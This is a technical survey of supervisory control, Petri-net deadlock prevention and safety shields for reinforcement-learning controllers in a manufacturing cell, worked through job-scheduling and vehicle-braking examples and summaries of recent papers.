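Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed supervisory control theory in the 1980s. It describes a plant as a set of states and the events that lead from one to another. A supervisor can prevent controllable events, such as the start of a job, but not uncontrollable ones, such as the end of an operation or a buffer failure.

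A supervisor is nonblocking if the plant can reach a finished state from every state that the supervisor allows. It is maximally permissive if it disables no more events than it must. For a finite model in which the supervisor can observe all the events, a computer can calculate such a supervisor:

1. List all reachable states and delete the forbidden ones.
2. Delete every state that no longer has a path to a finished state.
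3. Delete every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a deleted state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The supervisor then disables each controllable event that leads to a deleted state.

With the buffer out of service, one job A and one job B can each be raw, on its first machine, on its second machine or finished, which gives 16 combinations. Two of these would put both jobs on the same machine. Another, with each job on its second machine, cannot be reached without a buffer. Of the 13 states left, only the one with A on M1 and B on M2 has no path to completion. The jobs enter this state if B starts on M2 while A is on M1, or if A starts on M1 while B is on M2. The supervisor disables each start only in that situation, which leaves the other 12 states available.

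If the buffer works now but could fail permanently at any moment, the state with both parts on their first machines is one uncontrollable event away from a deadlock, so step 3 deletes it. The supervisor therefore never lets both parts occupy their first machines together, even while the buffer is working.

Adding a repair event makes the procedure keep the deadlocked state, because that state can now reach completion if somebody repairs the buffer. "Nonblocking" only means that completion is possible. If the cell has to keep producing during a two-day repair, the engineer must leave the repair out of this calculation or add a separate requirement.

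### Petri nets and control places

A Petri net describes the same plant without listing its states. It has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which move them. In the example cell, the places "M1 free", "M2 free" and "buffer free" start with one token each. Starting job A on M1 takes the token from "M1 free" and puts one in "A on M1, first operation". Moving A to M2 takes the token from "M2 free" and returns one to "M1 free". A transition can fire only if each of its input places holds a token. The number of tokens in each place, called the marking, is the state of the plant.

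If $M$ is the marking as a column of numbers, firing transition $t$ gives

$$M' = M + C(\cdot,t)$$

where the column $C(\cdot,t)$ lists how many tokens $t$ adds to or takes from each place.

Deadlocks in such nets often involve a siphon. This is a set of places for which every transition that adds a token to the set also takes one from it. Once a siphon is empty, it stays empty. The example cell has a siphon with five places:

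- M1 free
- M2 free
- buffer free
- A on M2, second operation
- B on M1, second operation

The siphon starts with three tokens. Let $h$ be the number of parts that have started but have not yet reached their second machine. Each such part occupies a machine or the buffer and keeps one token out of the siphon, so the siphon holds $3-h$ tokens. At $h=3$, the siphon is empty, the buffer is full, and each machine holds a part that needs the other machine. This is the deadlock listed among the cell's hazards.

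To prevent it, the engineer adds a control place $p_c$, which exists only in the software and holds

$$m(p_c) = 2 - h$$

tokens. Every job takes a token from $p_c$ when it starts and returns it on reaching its second machine. Moving a part into the buffer changes nothing, because the part still has its second operation ahead. The mask permits a new job only if $p_c$ holds a token. In this cell, the rule is also maximally permissive, since all parts can still finish from any state with $h \le 2$ as long as the equipment works.

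Without the buffer, the siphon starts with two tokens, and the limit falls to $h \le 1$. What the mask should do when the buffer fails depends on where the parts are:

- If a part is inside the buffer, it keeps its token until the repair. That leaves one token for the other jobs, which is the correct number.
- If the buffer is empty and $p_c$ holds a token, the mask withdraws one and production continues.
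- If the buffer is empty and $p_c$ is too, then A is on M1 and B is on M2. The cell is already in a deadlock, and no new rule for starting jobs can resolve it.

A real buffer can fail whether or not $p_c$ holds a token. If an engineer tried to rule out the third case by drawing an arc from $p_c$ to the failure transition, the buffer in the model could fail only while $p_c$ held a token, so a proof based on this net would not apply to the real buffer.

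Preventing the third case requires $h \le 1$ at all times, even while the buffer works, which reduces throughput. Suppose every operation takes ten minutes and transfers take no time. With two tokens, A and B start together, swap machines after ten minutes and finish after 20. With one token, B must wait until A leaves M2, and the pair takes 40 minutes. The loss shrinks if the dispatcher groups similar jobs. Five A jobs followed by five B jobs take 120 minutes under the stricter rule, compared with 100 minutes for five pairs under the looser one. A policy trained with the stricter mask could learn to group jobs this way. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends mainly on how often the buffer fails and how long it takes to clear a jam.

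### A supervisor for failed resources

Bagheri, Aghaazizi and Doustmohammadi (2024), in *A Novel Supervisory Control Algorithm to Avoid Deadlock in a Manufacturing System*, design control places for a plant whose resources can fail. They give the unreliable resource a recovery place and two uncontrollable transitions. A failure moves one token from the resource's place to the recovery place, and a repair moves it back. The controller counts the tokens in the recovery place and switches to the rules prepared for that number of failed units.

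If every unit has failed, the controller stops new jobs from entering any line that needs the resource. If some units still work, it adds control places. To find them, the team divides the markings into admissible and forbidden ones and looks for weights $a_i$ and a limit $b$ such that

$$\sum_i a_i\, m(p_i) \le b$$

holds for every admissible marking and fails for the forbidden ones. A single inequality may not exclude all of them, in which case the solver uses several, each with its own control place. The limit $h \le 2$ in the example cell is an inequality of this kind with all its weights equal to 1.

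The method aims to keep the plant free of deadlock after a failure, under fairly strict assumptions. The net must be free of deadlock before the failure, only one type of resource can fail, and it can fail only while idle. The controller also acts only if the failure happens in a "robust" state, from which lines that do not need the failed resource can carry on. A failure in any other state leads to a deadlock, according to the paper. In the third case of the example cell, the buffer fails while idle, but the state is not robust.

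The test system is a net with three production lines, in which the unreliable resource has two units. It has 23 reachable markings in normal operation. Losing one unit leaves 19 and makes a deadlock possible, which the added control places are meant to prevent. Losing both leaves seven, and only the third line can keep running. The study reports error-free operation but gives no throughput figures or results from repeated random failures. It demonstrates the method on a model small enough to check by listing its states, and provides little evidence of how the method would perform in a plant.

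### Multi-agent learning on a Petri net

*Dynamic Scheduling for Flexible Manufacturing Systems Based on Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a Petri net as both the training environment and the source of the masks. Each production line has its own agent, which observes the tokens in its part of the net, the estimated remaining work, and how much each machine has been used so far. Training is centralized, but each agent makes its own decisions in operation.

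The team combines several transitions into one action to shorten the sequence of decisions. It divides the transitions into explicit ones, which an agent chooses, and implicit ones, which fire only when an explicit one needs them. The software works out the possible combinations in advance from the structure of the net. At each step, the mask removes the combinations that the current marking does not allow, but it always permits waiting.

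The main worked example has four machines, R1 to R4. Jobs of type L1 go through R1, then R2 or R3, then R4. Jobs of type L2 go through R4, R3 and R1. With one job of each type, the full net has 26 reachable markings, and the combined actions reduce these to 11. One of the 26 is a deadlock like the one in the example cell, in which the L1 job on R3 waits for R4 and the L2 job on R4 waits for R3. The smaller set excludes it because the L2 job's entry into R4 and its move to R3 are now one action, so the job enters R4 only if it can also continue to R3.

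This is useful, but it results from one particular division of the transitions, and the paper contains no proof that other divisions or other plants are free of deadlock. The mask guarantees only that each agent's action is feasible in the current marking. If two agents' actions conflict, the environment rejects the joint action and penalizes all the agents. Some central component therefore has to detect such conflicts during operation too. If the trained agents always pick their highest-scoring action and nothing else in the plant changes, they could repeat the same conflict indefinitely. Ali and colleagues' sequential check avoids this.

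The team tested the method in simulation on 36 benchmark plants with random disruptions. During each run, between one and five new jobs arrived, customers cancelled jobs, and machines broke down and returned after random repair times. The team ran each method 20 times per plant. The learned scheduler had the shortest average makespan, the time until the last job finishes, on every plant. On the first 20 plants, its makespan averaged 8.1% less than that of a rule that runs the shortest operation first, and 14.1% less than that of one that runs the longest first. The gain over the shortest-first rule ranged from about 1% to 20%. Each decision took less than half a second, which is fast enough for most dispatching.

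He and colleagues compared the learned scheduler only with simple dispatching rules and a version of itself without the combined actions, not with a supervisor designed to prevent deadlock. They say that combined actions reduce deadlocks but do not report how many occurred. The results are good evidence of shorter schedules in simulation but weak evidence about deadlocks.

The failure model also does not cover a breakdown halfway through an operation on a machine with room for one part. It represents a failure by removing a token from the machine's resource place, but that place is already empty when the machine is busy. In a real cell, such a breakdown may leave a half-finished part that no other job can get past.

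Adding a control place would give this method the guarantee against deadlock that it lacks. The learned agents would still choose among jobs, but the mask would allow a move only if it was feasible and a control token was free. Because the guarantee would come from the structure of the net, it would still hold after retraining.

### The growing number of states

The example cell has few enough states to check by hand, but ten machines with four possible conditions each have about a million combinations, and 20 machines have about a trillion. If each of the 20 can also be working or broken, the number grows by another factor of a million. This growth, called state explosion, affects supervisory control because the standard procedure works through the list of states. A Petri net grows only in proportion to the plant, but methods that examine all its markings have the same problem.

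One response is to prove a limit from the net's structure, as in the siphon argument for $h \le 2$. This works well for a small cell, but finding every siphon in a large plant is itself difficult. Bagheri and colleagues also mention algebraic methods that separate the markings without listing them all.

Another option is a conservative test at each decision. The Banker's algorithm, from computer operating systems, grants a request only if it can find an order in which all current jobs could still finish. Bagheri and colleagues credit Lawley and Sulistyono with an early version for factories with unreliable resources. Such a test may reject safe requests, which can reduce throughput. An overly strict mask also harms training, since a policy that is rarely allowed more than one or two actions has little chance of finding a better schedule.

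### Masks computed from old data

All these guarantees require the mask to be computed from the current state. Krasowski and colleagues list among the limits of provably safe learning the requirement that the system observe its state correctly, within known error bounds. In a factory, the dispatcher's records may lag several seconds behind the shop floor.

A late message is more serious when it reports a lost resource than when it reports a released one. If B has moved to its second machine but the message arrives late, the control place shows one token too few, and the next job waits a little longer than necessary. If the message about a failed buffer arrives late, the control place shows one token too many, and the mask may then permit the start that deadlocks the cell.

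Old data can also cause the software to approve too many requests when nothing has failed. If one token is left and two requests arrive almost together, software that checks both against the same snapshot will approve both. A single component therefore has to check for a token and remove it in one indivisible step. The job should hold its token until a sensor confirms that the part has reached its second machine. A command that times out must not return the token, because the arm may have moved the part even though the confirmation was lost.

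To guard against uncontrollable events when the records may be up to five seconds old, the mask should permit an action only if it would be admissible in every state the cell could have reached in those five seconds. For the example cell, this means treating the buffer as failed whenever its last status message is too old. The ordinary PLC can then check the buffer's status again immediately before it starts the job. This shortens the period in which a failure can go unnoticed, but it does not help if the buffer fails after the job has started.

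## Computing a shield for one controller

The limit of two started jobs in the example cell came from an argument about one particular Petri net. To build a shield, software instead takes a model of the equipment and a safety property, and computes which actions in each state still leave a way to stay safe. Computer scientists first developed shields for conventional control software, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) applied them to reinforcement learning. The simplest shield protects one controller and treats everything else in the cell, including the other vehicle, as that controller's environment.

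### A game against the environment

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes the computation as a game between the controller and its environment. The controller picks an action, and the environment then picks any outcome the model allows, such as a lost command or another vehicle pulling out. The controller loses if the system ever reaches an unsafe state. The game has no probabilities, so a one-in-a-million event counts as much as a daily one.

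The computation has five steps:

1. Divide positions, speeds and time into steps, so that the model has a finite number of states.
2. Mark the unsafe states.
3. Call a state dangerous if, whatever the controller does there, the environment has a response that leads to an unsafe or dangerous state.
4. Repeat step 3 until it adds no more states. The states that remain form the winning region $W$.
5. In each state of $W$, permit exactly those actions whose every possible outcome lies in $W$.

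Let $\text{Post}(s,a)$ be the set of states that can follow action $a$ in state $s$, and let $D_0$ be the unsafe states. Steps 3 and 5 are then

$$D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{s : \text{Post}(s,a) \cap D_k \neq \emptyset \text{ for every } a\}$$

$$\rho(s) = \{a : \text{Post}(s,a) \subseteq W\}$$

Könighofer and colleagues point out that this computation fits into supervisory control theory. Unlike the supervisor for jobs A and B, a shield that enforces only a safety property still allows the system to enter states from which no job can finish.

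The running time is proportional to the size of the game graph, but the model can omit anything irrelevant to the property. A shield against collisions needs V1's position and speed but not the job list. According to Könighofer and colleagues, current methods handle billions of states, though real applications may need far more.

### A vehicle approaches a pallet

Suppose V1 drives towards a pallet that blocks the aisle. Its distance $d$ from the pallet is a whole number of grid cells, and its speed $v$ is 0, 1 or 2 cells per step. At each step the policy makes V1 brake, hold its speed or accelerate, which changes $v$ by at most 1. V1 then moves at its new speed. The distance must always be at least 1.

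The unsafe states are those with $d \le 0$. The first pass of step 3 adds a single state, distance 1 at speed 2. V1 has not yet hit anything in that state, but it moves one cell even if it brakes, which brings it to distance 0. The second pass adds nothing. V1 therefore needs a distance of at least 2 at speed 2, and at least 1 at lower speeds.

Suppose V1 is at distance 3 with speed 1. If it accelerates, it moves two cells and arrives at distance 1 with speed 2. That state satisfies the requirement, but a collision is already unavoidable, so the shield forbids accelerating. If V1 starts at distance 4 instead, accelerating takes it to distance 2 with speed 2. The shield permits this because V1 can then brake to speed 1, which takes it to distance 1, and brake again to a standstill.

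The shield becomes stricter if the drive may miss one braking command and continue at its old speed. The state must then also record whether the miss has happened yet. At speed 2, V1 travels two cells during a missed command and still needs the usual distance of 2 afterward, so the required distance rises from 2 to 4. Accelerating at distance 4 would leave V1 at speed 2 with a distance of only 2, so the shield now forbids it.

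| Speed | Command | Smallest distance at which the shield permits it | The same, if V1 may miss one braking command |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Stay | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Accelerate | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | Brake | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | Hold | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | Accelerate | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | Brake | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | Hold | 4 | 6 |

If the model lets the drive miss any number of commands, the environment can always make it miss the next one. Every moving state then becomes dangerous, and the shield keeps V1 parked. The shield can let V1 move only if the model limits the number of misses, so the assumed limit of one needs evidence.

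### The most permissive shield and its theorem

The shield $\rho$ is the most permissive one because it allows every action that belongs to at least one safe strategy. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) restates the classical theorem that this shield makes every policy safe and leaves already safe policies unchanged.

Such a shield exists because safe strategies for this kind of property can be mixed freely. Each permitted action leads to a state in $W$, and every state in $W$ has at least one permitted action, so V1 can follow one strategy now and a different one at the next step. Strategies for liveness properties, such as eventually delivering a part, can't be mixed freely. Waiting one more step never makes delivery impossible, but a vehicle that always waits never delivers. A shield can keep V1 out of states from which delivery is impossible,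 such as those where its battery is flat, but guaranteeing delivery requires a further assumption about the policy, or a deadline.

The theorem assumes that:

- the model contains every transition that the real equipment can make,
- the system starts inside the winning region,
- the shield receives the correct, current state, and
- the equipment receives the action that the shield permitted, at the time step the model assumes.

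It assumes nothing about the policy, so it depends entirely on the model and the signals. Discretisation alone can break the first condition if the grid rounds a braking distance down. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) deal with this in a driving simulator by overestimating the car's acceleration and underestimating its braking.

### Filtering before or after the choice

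A pre-shield masks the actions that the game does not permit, and a post-shield replaces unsafe actions after the policy chooses them. Könighofer and colleagues note that pre-shields need a learning algorithm that accepts a mask, while post-shields work with any algorithm. With a post-shield, the training software should credit the reward to the action that V1 executed. Otherwise the policy learns that accelerating at distance 3 has the consequences of braking.

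A post-shield also needs a rule for choosing the replacement action. At distance 3 and speed 1, for example, the shield permits both holding and braking. Cano Córdoba and colleagues propose ranking the resulting states either by robustness, the length of the shortest path to an unsafe state, or by controllability, the longest observation delay under which the state stays safe. In their tests, the two rules produced almost the same intervention rate, and robustness took less computation. Both favour caution over throughput. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, instead simulate the safe options a few steps ahead and update the policy's estimate of their value. In their grid worlds, even a short look-ahead could be enough to find the best path.

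### Shielding during training

If V1 learns on the real floor, the shield has to be active from the first trial. Most factory policies learn in simulation, where a collision does no damage, so shielding them during training is justified only if it helps them learn better.

Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone to avoid a second drone that tries to hit it. The shielded agent never collided, and it learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed because the shield handled the hardest part. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward. They also warn that a shield can hinder learning, since experience of unsafe states can help an agent generalise and a restrictive shield can keep it from finding the best route.

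Using the shield only in operation keeps the guarantee but can reduce performance. If V1 learned without a shield to approach at full speed and brake at the last moment, the shield will intervene on every trip, and the throughput measured in training will no longer apply. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect when the shield was replaced partway through training. In three of five test environments, rewards fell temporarily after updates because the agent in effect faced a different environment. According to Könighofer and colleagues, learning algorithms that normally converge still do so under a shield, but only if the shield stays fixed.

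Switching the shield off after training removes the guarantee, as it does with an action mask. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) notes that agents that keep exploring after they finish learning may violate safety. The sensible default is to train V1 with the same shield that will run on the floor, and to repeat the performance tests whenever engineers change the shield.

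### Probabilistic shields

Suppose that V1 misses each braking command with a probability of 1%, independently and without any limit on the number of misses. The classical shield would park it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) proposed to tolerate a small risk instead. The risk of an action is

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, p_{\min}(s')$$

where $p_{\min}(s')$ is the probability of reaching an unsafe state from $s'$ if the controller acts as safely as possible from then on. In a common version of the method, the shield permits an action if its risk is at most a threshold $\delta$.

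When V1 is at speed 1 and distance 4, accelerating carries a risk of about 2%, because it brings V1 to distance 2 at speed 2, where V1 needs two successful braking commands in a row. The risk is about 1% at distance 5 and 0.02% at distance 6. With $\delta = 0.1\%$, the shield therefore permits acceleration only at distance 6 or more.

This limit applies to each action separately. If V1 accelerates at distance 6 on each of 500 trips a day, it collides once every ten days on average, even though no action exceeds the limit. Risk also accumulates within a single run. In an example by Könighofer and colleagues, an agent makes four moves and can choose, at each move, an action that fails with probability 0.1. A shield that limits the risk to 0.1 permits this action every time, because the agent could still behave safely afterwards. An agent that takes it four times fails with probability $1 -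 0.9^4$, or about 34%.

Könighofer and colleagues knowingly accept this weakness, because the alternative blocks actions over past risks that did not lead to failure. Heck and colleagues prove that shields cannot always avoid this trade-off. For any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model in which no shield is both safe and maximally permissive. In their example, the limit is 50% and the agent moves to one of two states with equal probability. Each state offers a safe action and an unsafe action that always leads to failure. A policy that takes the unsafe action in only one state meets the limit, while a policy that takes it in both always fails. A shield that observes the unsafe action in the first state cannot tell which policy the agent is following, because the run never visits the second state. Blocking the action may interfere with a safe policy, but allowing it in both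 states lets the unsafe policy through.

Their solution gives up some permissiveness. The new shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. It then goes through recorded decisions, each with the history that led to it, and adds a decision only if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. The result depends on the order of the records, since an early addition can use up the allowed risk and leave too little for a more useful one. An online version adds decisions between runs. Adding them during a run would break the guarantee, because switching between shields partway through can be unsafe even if each shield is safe on its own.

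The team compared these shields on four small models, with three agents and three risk limits per model. The table shows some of the results for an agent that pursues reward and ignores safety. The per-action shield limits how much each action may add to the lowest achievable risk. Each cell gives the probability of failure and, where a shield was used, the share of the agent's actions it allowed.

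| Task and limit | No shield | Per-action shield | Zero-risk shield | Online shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power management, 1% | 47.9% | 47.9%, all allowed | 0%, 77% allowed | 1.0%, 79% allowed |
| Drone delivery, 5% | 24.0% | 0.1%, 21% allowed | 0%, 21% allowed | 4.9%, 25% allowed |
| Drone delivery, 20% | 24.0% | 24.0%, all allowed | 0%, 21% allowed | 16.0%, 54% allowed |

The per-action shield either blocked nearly as much as the zero-risk shield or blocked nothing. The online shield stayed within the limit, but when the limit was strict, it allowed little more than the zero-risk shield. A factory would want strict limits, so the practical gain for it looks small. The method also requires knowing all the probabilities, and its limit covers only one run.

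*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead adds safety information to the state. The agent learns in this extended model, where the shield gives a strict safety guarantee during and after training. This method suits a new policy better than one already trained.

How far a shield looks ahead can affect both safety and reward. Many probabilistic shields count only the risk within the next $h$ steps, because even a tiny recurring risk becomes a certainty over unlimited time. Brorholt and colleagues tested shielding on a task where the agent chooses between a safe road and a risky one with a higher reward, each 100 steps long. With a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, the final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes, the same as without a shield. With 100 steps or more, it was unsafe in none. In another task, extending the look-ahead from 6 to 200 steps cut unsafe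 episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but also cut the reward from 24.6 to 1.2.

### A shielding tool

Building a shield used to require considerable expertise in formal methods. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a library that connects an existing shield generator to Gymnasium, a common programming interface for reinforcement learning. The user supplies a model, a safety property and a threshold. TempestPy computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and then works as a pre-shield or a post-shield. If no action meets the threshold, the pre-shield offers the least risky ones.

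The tool came with two grid-world demonstrations, with results averaged over five training runs each. In one, the agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava. Agents with shield thresholds of 1% and 0.1% had only a few accidents during training, while the unshielded agent kept having them even after it had learned the task reasonably well. In the other, a shield with a threshold of zero protected the agent from a pursuer that the unshielded agent never learned to evade.

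TempestPy limits the risk of each action, so Heck and colleagues' objection applies to it at any threshold above zero. The paper's claim that the shield provably enforces the threshold holds for a whole run only when the threshold is zero. The tool also lists every state explicitly, which restricts it to small models. For V1, an engineer would have to write the model by hand, along with a function that translates sensor readings into model states. Like an error in the model, an error in that function would break the guarantee, and the shield computation would not reveal it.

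### Sensor error and delayed observation

If the distance sensor may be wrong by one cell, a reading of 4 can mean a true distance of 3. As with the dispatcher's old data, the shield therefore permits only actions that are safe in every state consistent with the reading. V1 may then accelerate from speed 1 only at a reading of 5 or more. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly, so the proof does not cover a pallet that the camera misses.

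Delay has a similar effect, but only when the environment can behave in more than one way. If V1 obeys every command and the pallet stays where it is, an old reading and the commands sent since then determine the present state exactly. Now suppose V1 may miss one command, and is at distance 5 and speed 2 when it is sent a braking command. Afterwards it is either at distance 4 with speed 1 or, if it missed the command, at distance 3 with speed 2. With current data, the shield would let V1 hold its speed in the first case and require it to brake in the second, but with data one step old it has to require braking in both.

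Checking all the states that V1 could be in now is not always enough, because the next decision will also rely on old data. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore solve the whole game under delay. Their algorithm first finds the winning region without delay and discards the states outside it. It then solves the game for a delay of one step and continues, one step at a time, up to the longest delay they assume. In the worst case, the computation grows exponentially with the delay.

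The team tested this on a simulated crossing of two cars, with distances in steps of 2 m, speeds in steps of 1 m/s and time in steps of half a second, which gives about 1.1 million combinations. Computing the shield took 13 seconds for a one-step delay and 167 seconds for a three-step delay. The shielded car avoided a collision in every scenario tested, and it braked earlier as the delay grew. In a second test, with pedestrians, rounding errors occasionally brought the car into states where the shield permitted no action. No violation followed, but the proof does not cover those states, and a controller on a real vehicle would need a defined response to them.

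### A model that is wrong or out of date

An absolute shield doesn't use probabilities, so a wrong estimate of how often V1 misses a command doesn't affect it, but a transition missing from the model can make it unsafe. The first shield for V1 has no missed commands in its model and permits acceleration at distance 4. If the drive then ignores one braking command, V1 hits the pallet even though the shield worked as designed. *Compositional shield synthesis* likewise warns that its shielded agent may violate the specification if the model's graph differs from the real system's.

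Probabilistic shields also need accurate transition probabilities, which Brorholt and colleagues estimate during training. They assume that the transition graph is known and count how often each transition occurs. They compute an interval for each probability from these counts and rebuild the shield every 1,000 episodes. A robust shield uses the worst values in the intervals, while an optimistic one uses the best. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the robust shield blocks the action and the optimistic one permits it.

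Intervals with a statistical guarantee narrow slowly as data accumulates. After 1,000 braking commands without a miss, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for such estimates, still allows a miss rate of up to about 4% at 95% confidence. The team's default method uses narrower intervals without that guarantee.

In most of the five environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield with the true probabilities. But in a simulated aircraft task, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, although the shield's risk limit was 5%. The agent had found a mediocre route early, and the shield kept it on that route because there was too little data on other routes to count them as safe. To reduce this problem, the team lets the agent ignore the shield in the 5% of steps in which it explores at random. Such unshielded steps are acceptable in a simulator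 but not with a real machine.

Other recent work tries to keep a safety guarantee while the model improves. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also learns a model with bounds on its errors, and proves under stated assumptions that, with high confidence, its shield is safe on the true system throughout learning. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) uses one set of data to propose a larger safe region and a separate set to certify it, and replaces the old region only if the new one passes. Engineers could copy this separation without the rest of the method, so that a lucky batch of data isn't used both to propose a looser shield and to confirm it.

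The equipment may also change after training, for instance when V1's brakes wear. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) infers such hidden changes during operation and blocks actions when its predictions are too uncertain. It reduced violations in simulated tests, but its theory bounds only an average cost rate. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) goes further by leaving the unknown quantities as parameters in the safety proof, filling them in from observations, and tracking the remaining safety budget.

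An adaptive shield cannot help if it detects the change too late. Suppose V1 is at distance 3 and speed 2, which is safe as long as every braking command works. If the software then detects that V1 may miss a command and switches to the stricter shield, V1 is already outside the new winning region, which starts at distance 4 for that speed. Engineers who expect brake wear should therefore design the first shield for the worst permitted wear and loosen it only where tests on the actual vehicle justify it.

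## Coordinating shields across several agents

A shield that protects only V1 has to treat V2 as part of the environment and assume V2 may do anything the model allows. If V2 can drive into the aisle at any time, V1 never has a safe moment to enter, and the same is true for V2 with respect to V1. Both vehicles then wait at their ends of the aisle forever. They can cross only if each shield can rely on some restriction on the other vehicle's behavior.

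### A promise between two agents

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) illustrates the problem with two agents that each choose 0 or 1. Every joint action is safe unless both choose 1. The team earns most when agent 1 chooses 1 and agent 2 chooses 0, written (1,0). In the aisle, 1 would mean "enter" and 0 would mean "wait", and V1 would be carrying the urgent part.

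| Shield | Agent 1 may choose | Agent 2 may choose | Possible joint actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central | Depends on agent 2 | Depends on agent 1 | (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) |
| Purely local | 0 | 0 | (0,0) |
| Local, with a promise by agent 2 always to choose 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | (0,0), (1,0) |

The central shield checks both choices together, so it blocks only (1,1). A purely local shield permits an action only if it is safe whatever the other agent does. This rules out 1 for both agents, so the team loses its best action. If agent 2's shield guarantees that agent 2 always chooses 0, agent 1 can safely choose 1.

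The promise rules out (0,1), and no other promise could keep both (0,1) and (1,0), because if each agent may independently choose 1, both may do so at once. Without communication, the shields can only permit a "rectangle" of joint actions, meaning every combination of the actions allowed to each agent. The designer has to find a rectangle that lies inside the safe set and contains the useful joint actions. In the aisle, the rectangle also has to change over time, because V2 never delivers anything if it always waits.

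### Central, factored and dynamic shields

ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, built a central shield that receives all the agents' chosen actions before any agent moves. If the joint action is unsafe, the shield substitutes a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible. They tested it on four grid maps where two robots have to reach their targets without colliding. There were no collisions with the shield, and a few when the same learning algorithm ran without it. But they could not compute a central shield for more than two agents on these maps, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of agents.

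Their factored shields divide the floor into regions, each with its own shield. To cross a border, a robot must request permission from the shields on both sides, and it stays where it is if either denies the request. In the example cell, the aisle could be a region whose shield admits one vehicle at a time. Robots that stop instantly can always stay where they are, but V1 would need a response while it can still stop outside the aisle.

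Factored shields also prevented every collision, including in two tests with four agents. In the harder of these, unshielded agents collided about 14,400 times over 20,000 training episodes, though they also earned more reward. On most of the two-robot maps, robots earned nearly as much reward with factored shields as with the central one, but on one map the average reward fell from 73.9 to 38.0. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that switching between shields can cause delays, but the robots on that map took 30.0 steps instead of 28.4, so delay explains little of the lost reward.

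Dynamic shields merge when agents come close and split when the agents separate, instead of covering fixed regions. *Tackling Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Shielding (Student Abstract)* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) claims formal safety guarantees for this design in a simulated navigation task. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) objects that the dynamic shields in a related paper by Xiao's team look only $k$ steps ahead, which does not guarantee safety for all time.

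The objection matters for anything with momentum. In the earlier pallet example, a shield with $k=1$ would let V1 accelerate at distance 3 and speed 1, because the collision comes only in the second step. A longer lookahead helps, but it has to cover the longest braking manoeuvre and any situation that takes the vehicles many steps to escape, such as meeting in the middle of the aisle.

### Splitting a central shield

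In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis split a central shield into individual shields that need no communication. For each state, their algorithm picks one safe joint action and then tries to add more actions, one agent at a time. It keeps an addition if every new joint action is safe and each agent can still tell from its observations which state the shield is in.

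In the example with 0 and 1, the algorithm could start from (0,0) and allow agent 1 to choose 1 as well, but it would then have to refuse agent 2 the same option. If it tried agent 2 first, the team would end up with (0,1) and lose its best joint action. The order is arbitrary and does not depend on reward. Melcer and colleagues describe the effect as giving one agent the right of way.

In the test, two robots with five actions each had 25 joint actions. The central shield allowed 23.30 of them on average, and the split shields allowed 22.07. This average understates what the loss would be in the aisle, because most states in an open grid involve no conflict. The split shields become more cautious when the robots are close together, which is the situation that matters in a narrow aisle.

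Agents had no collisions with either the central shield or the split shields. The team reports comparable rewards, which seems fair overall. With random starting positions, however, the split shields scored 80.3 on one map, compared with 88.4 for the central shield, and 73.1 on another, compared with 78.1. Both gaps are more than two standard errors. In a second task, where the agents had momentum but could not observe speeds, the split shields scored higher than the central one.

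The splitting took less than 30 seconds, but computing the central shield beforehand still requires exponential computation. All the agents must also be able to work out the same summary of the situation, such as their relative positions. Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions of their environment models with subtle but serious bugs before they arrived at accurate ones, and the algorithm can't repair a central shield computed from a faulty model.

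### Promises in a fixed order

Engineers can avoid the central computation altogether if they write the promises first. Assume-guarantee reasoning is a method of proving a system safe one component at a time, where the proof for each component may assume that others keep certain promises. Brorholt and colleagues number the agents and let each rely only on those before it:

$$\langle \varphi_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \varphi_{i-1} \rangle \;\text{agent } i\; \langle \varphi_i \rangle$$

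Agent $i$ guarantees its promise $\varphi_i$ provided that agents 1 to $i-1$ keep theirs, so agent 1 relies on no other agent. The combined shields are safe if every agent has a shield that meets its condition and the promises together imply the system's safety requirement. Each shield needs only what its own agent observes, which keeps the computation small.

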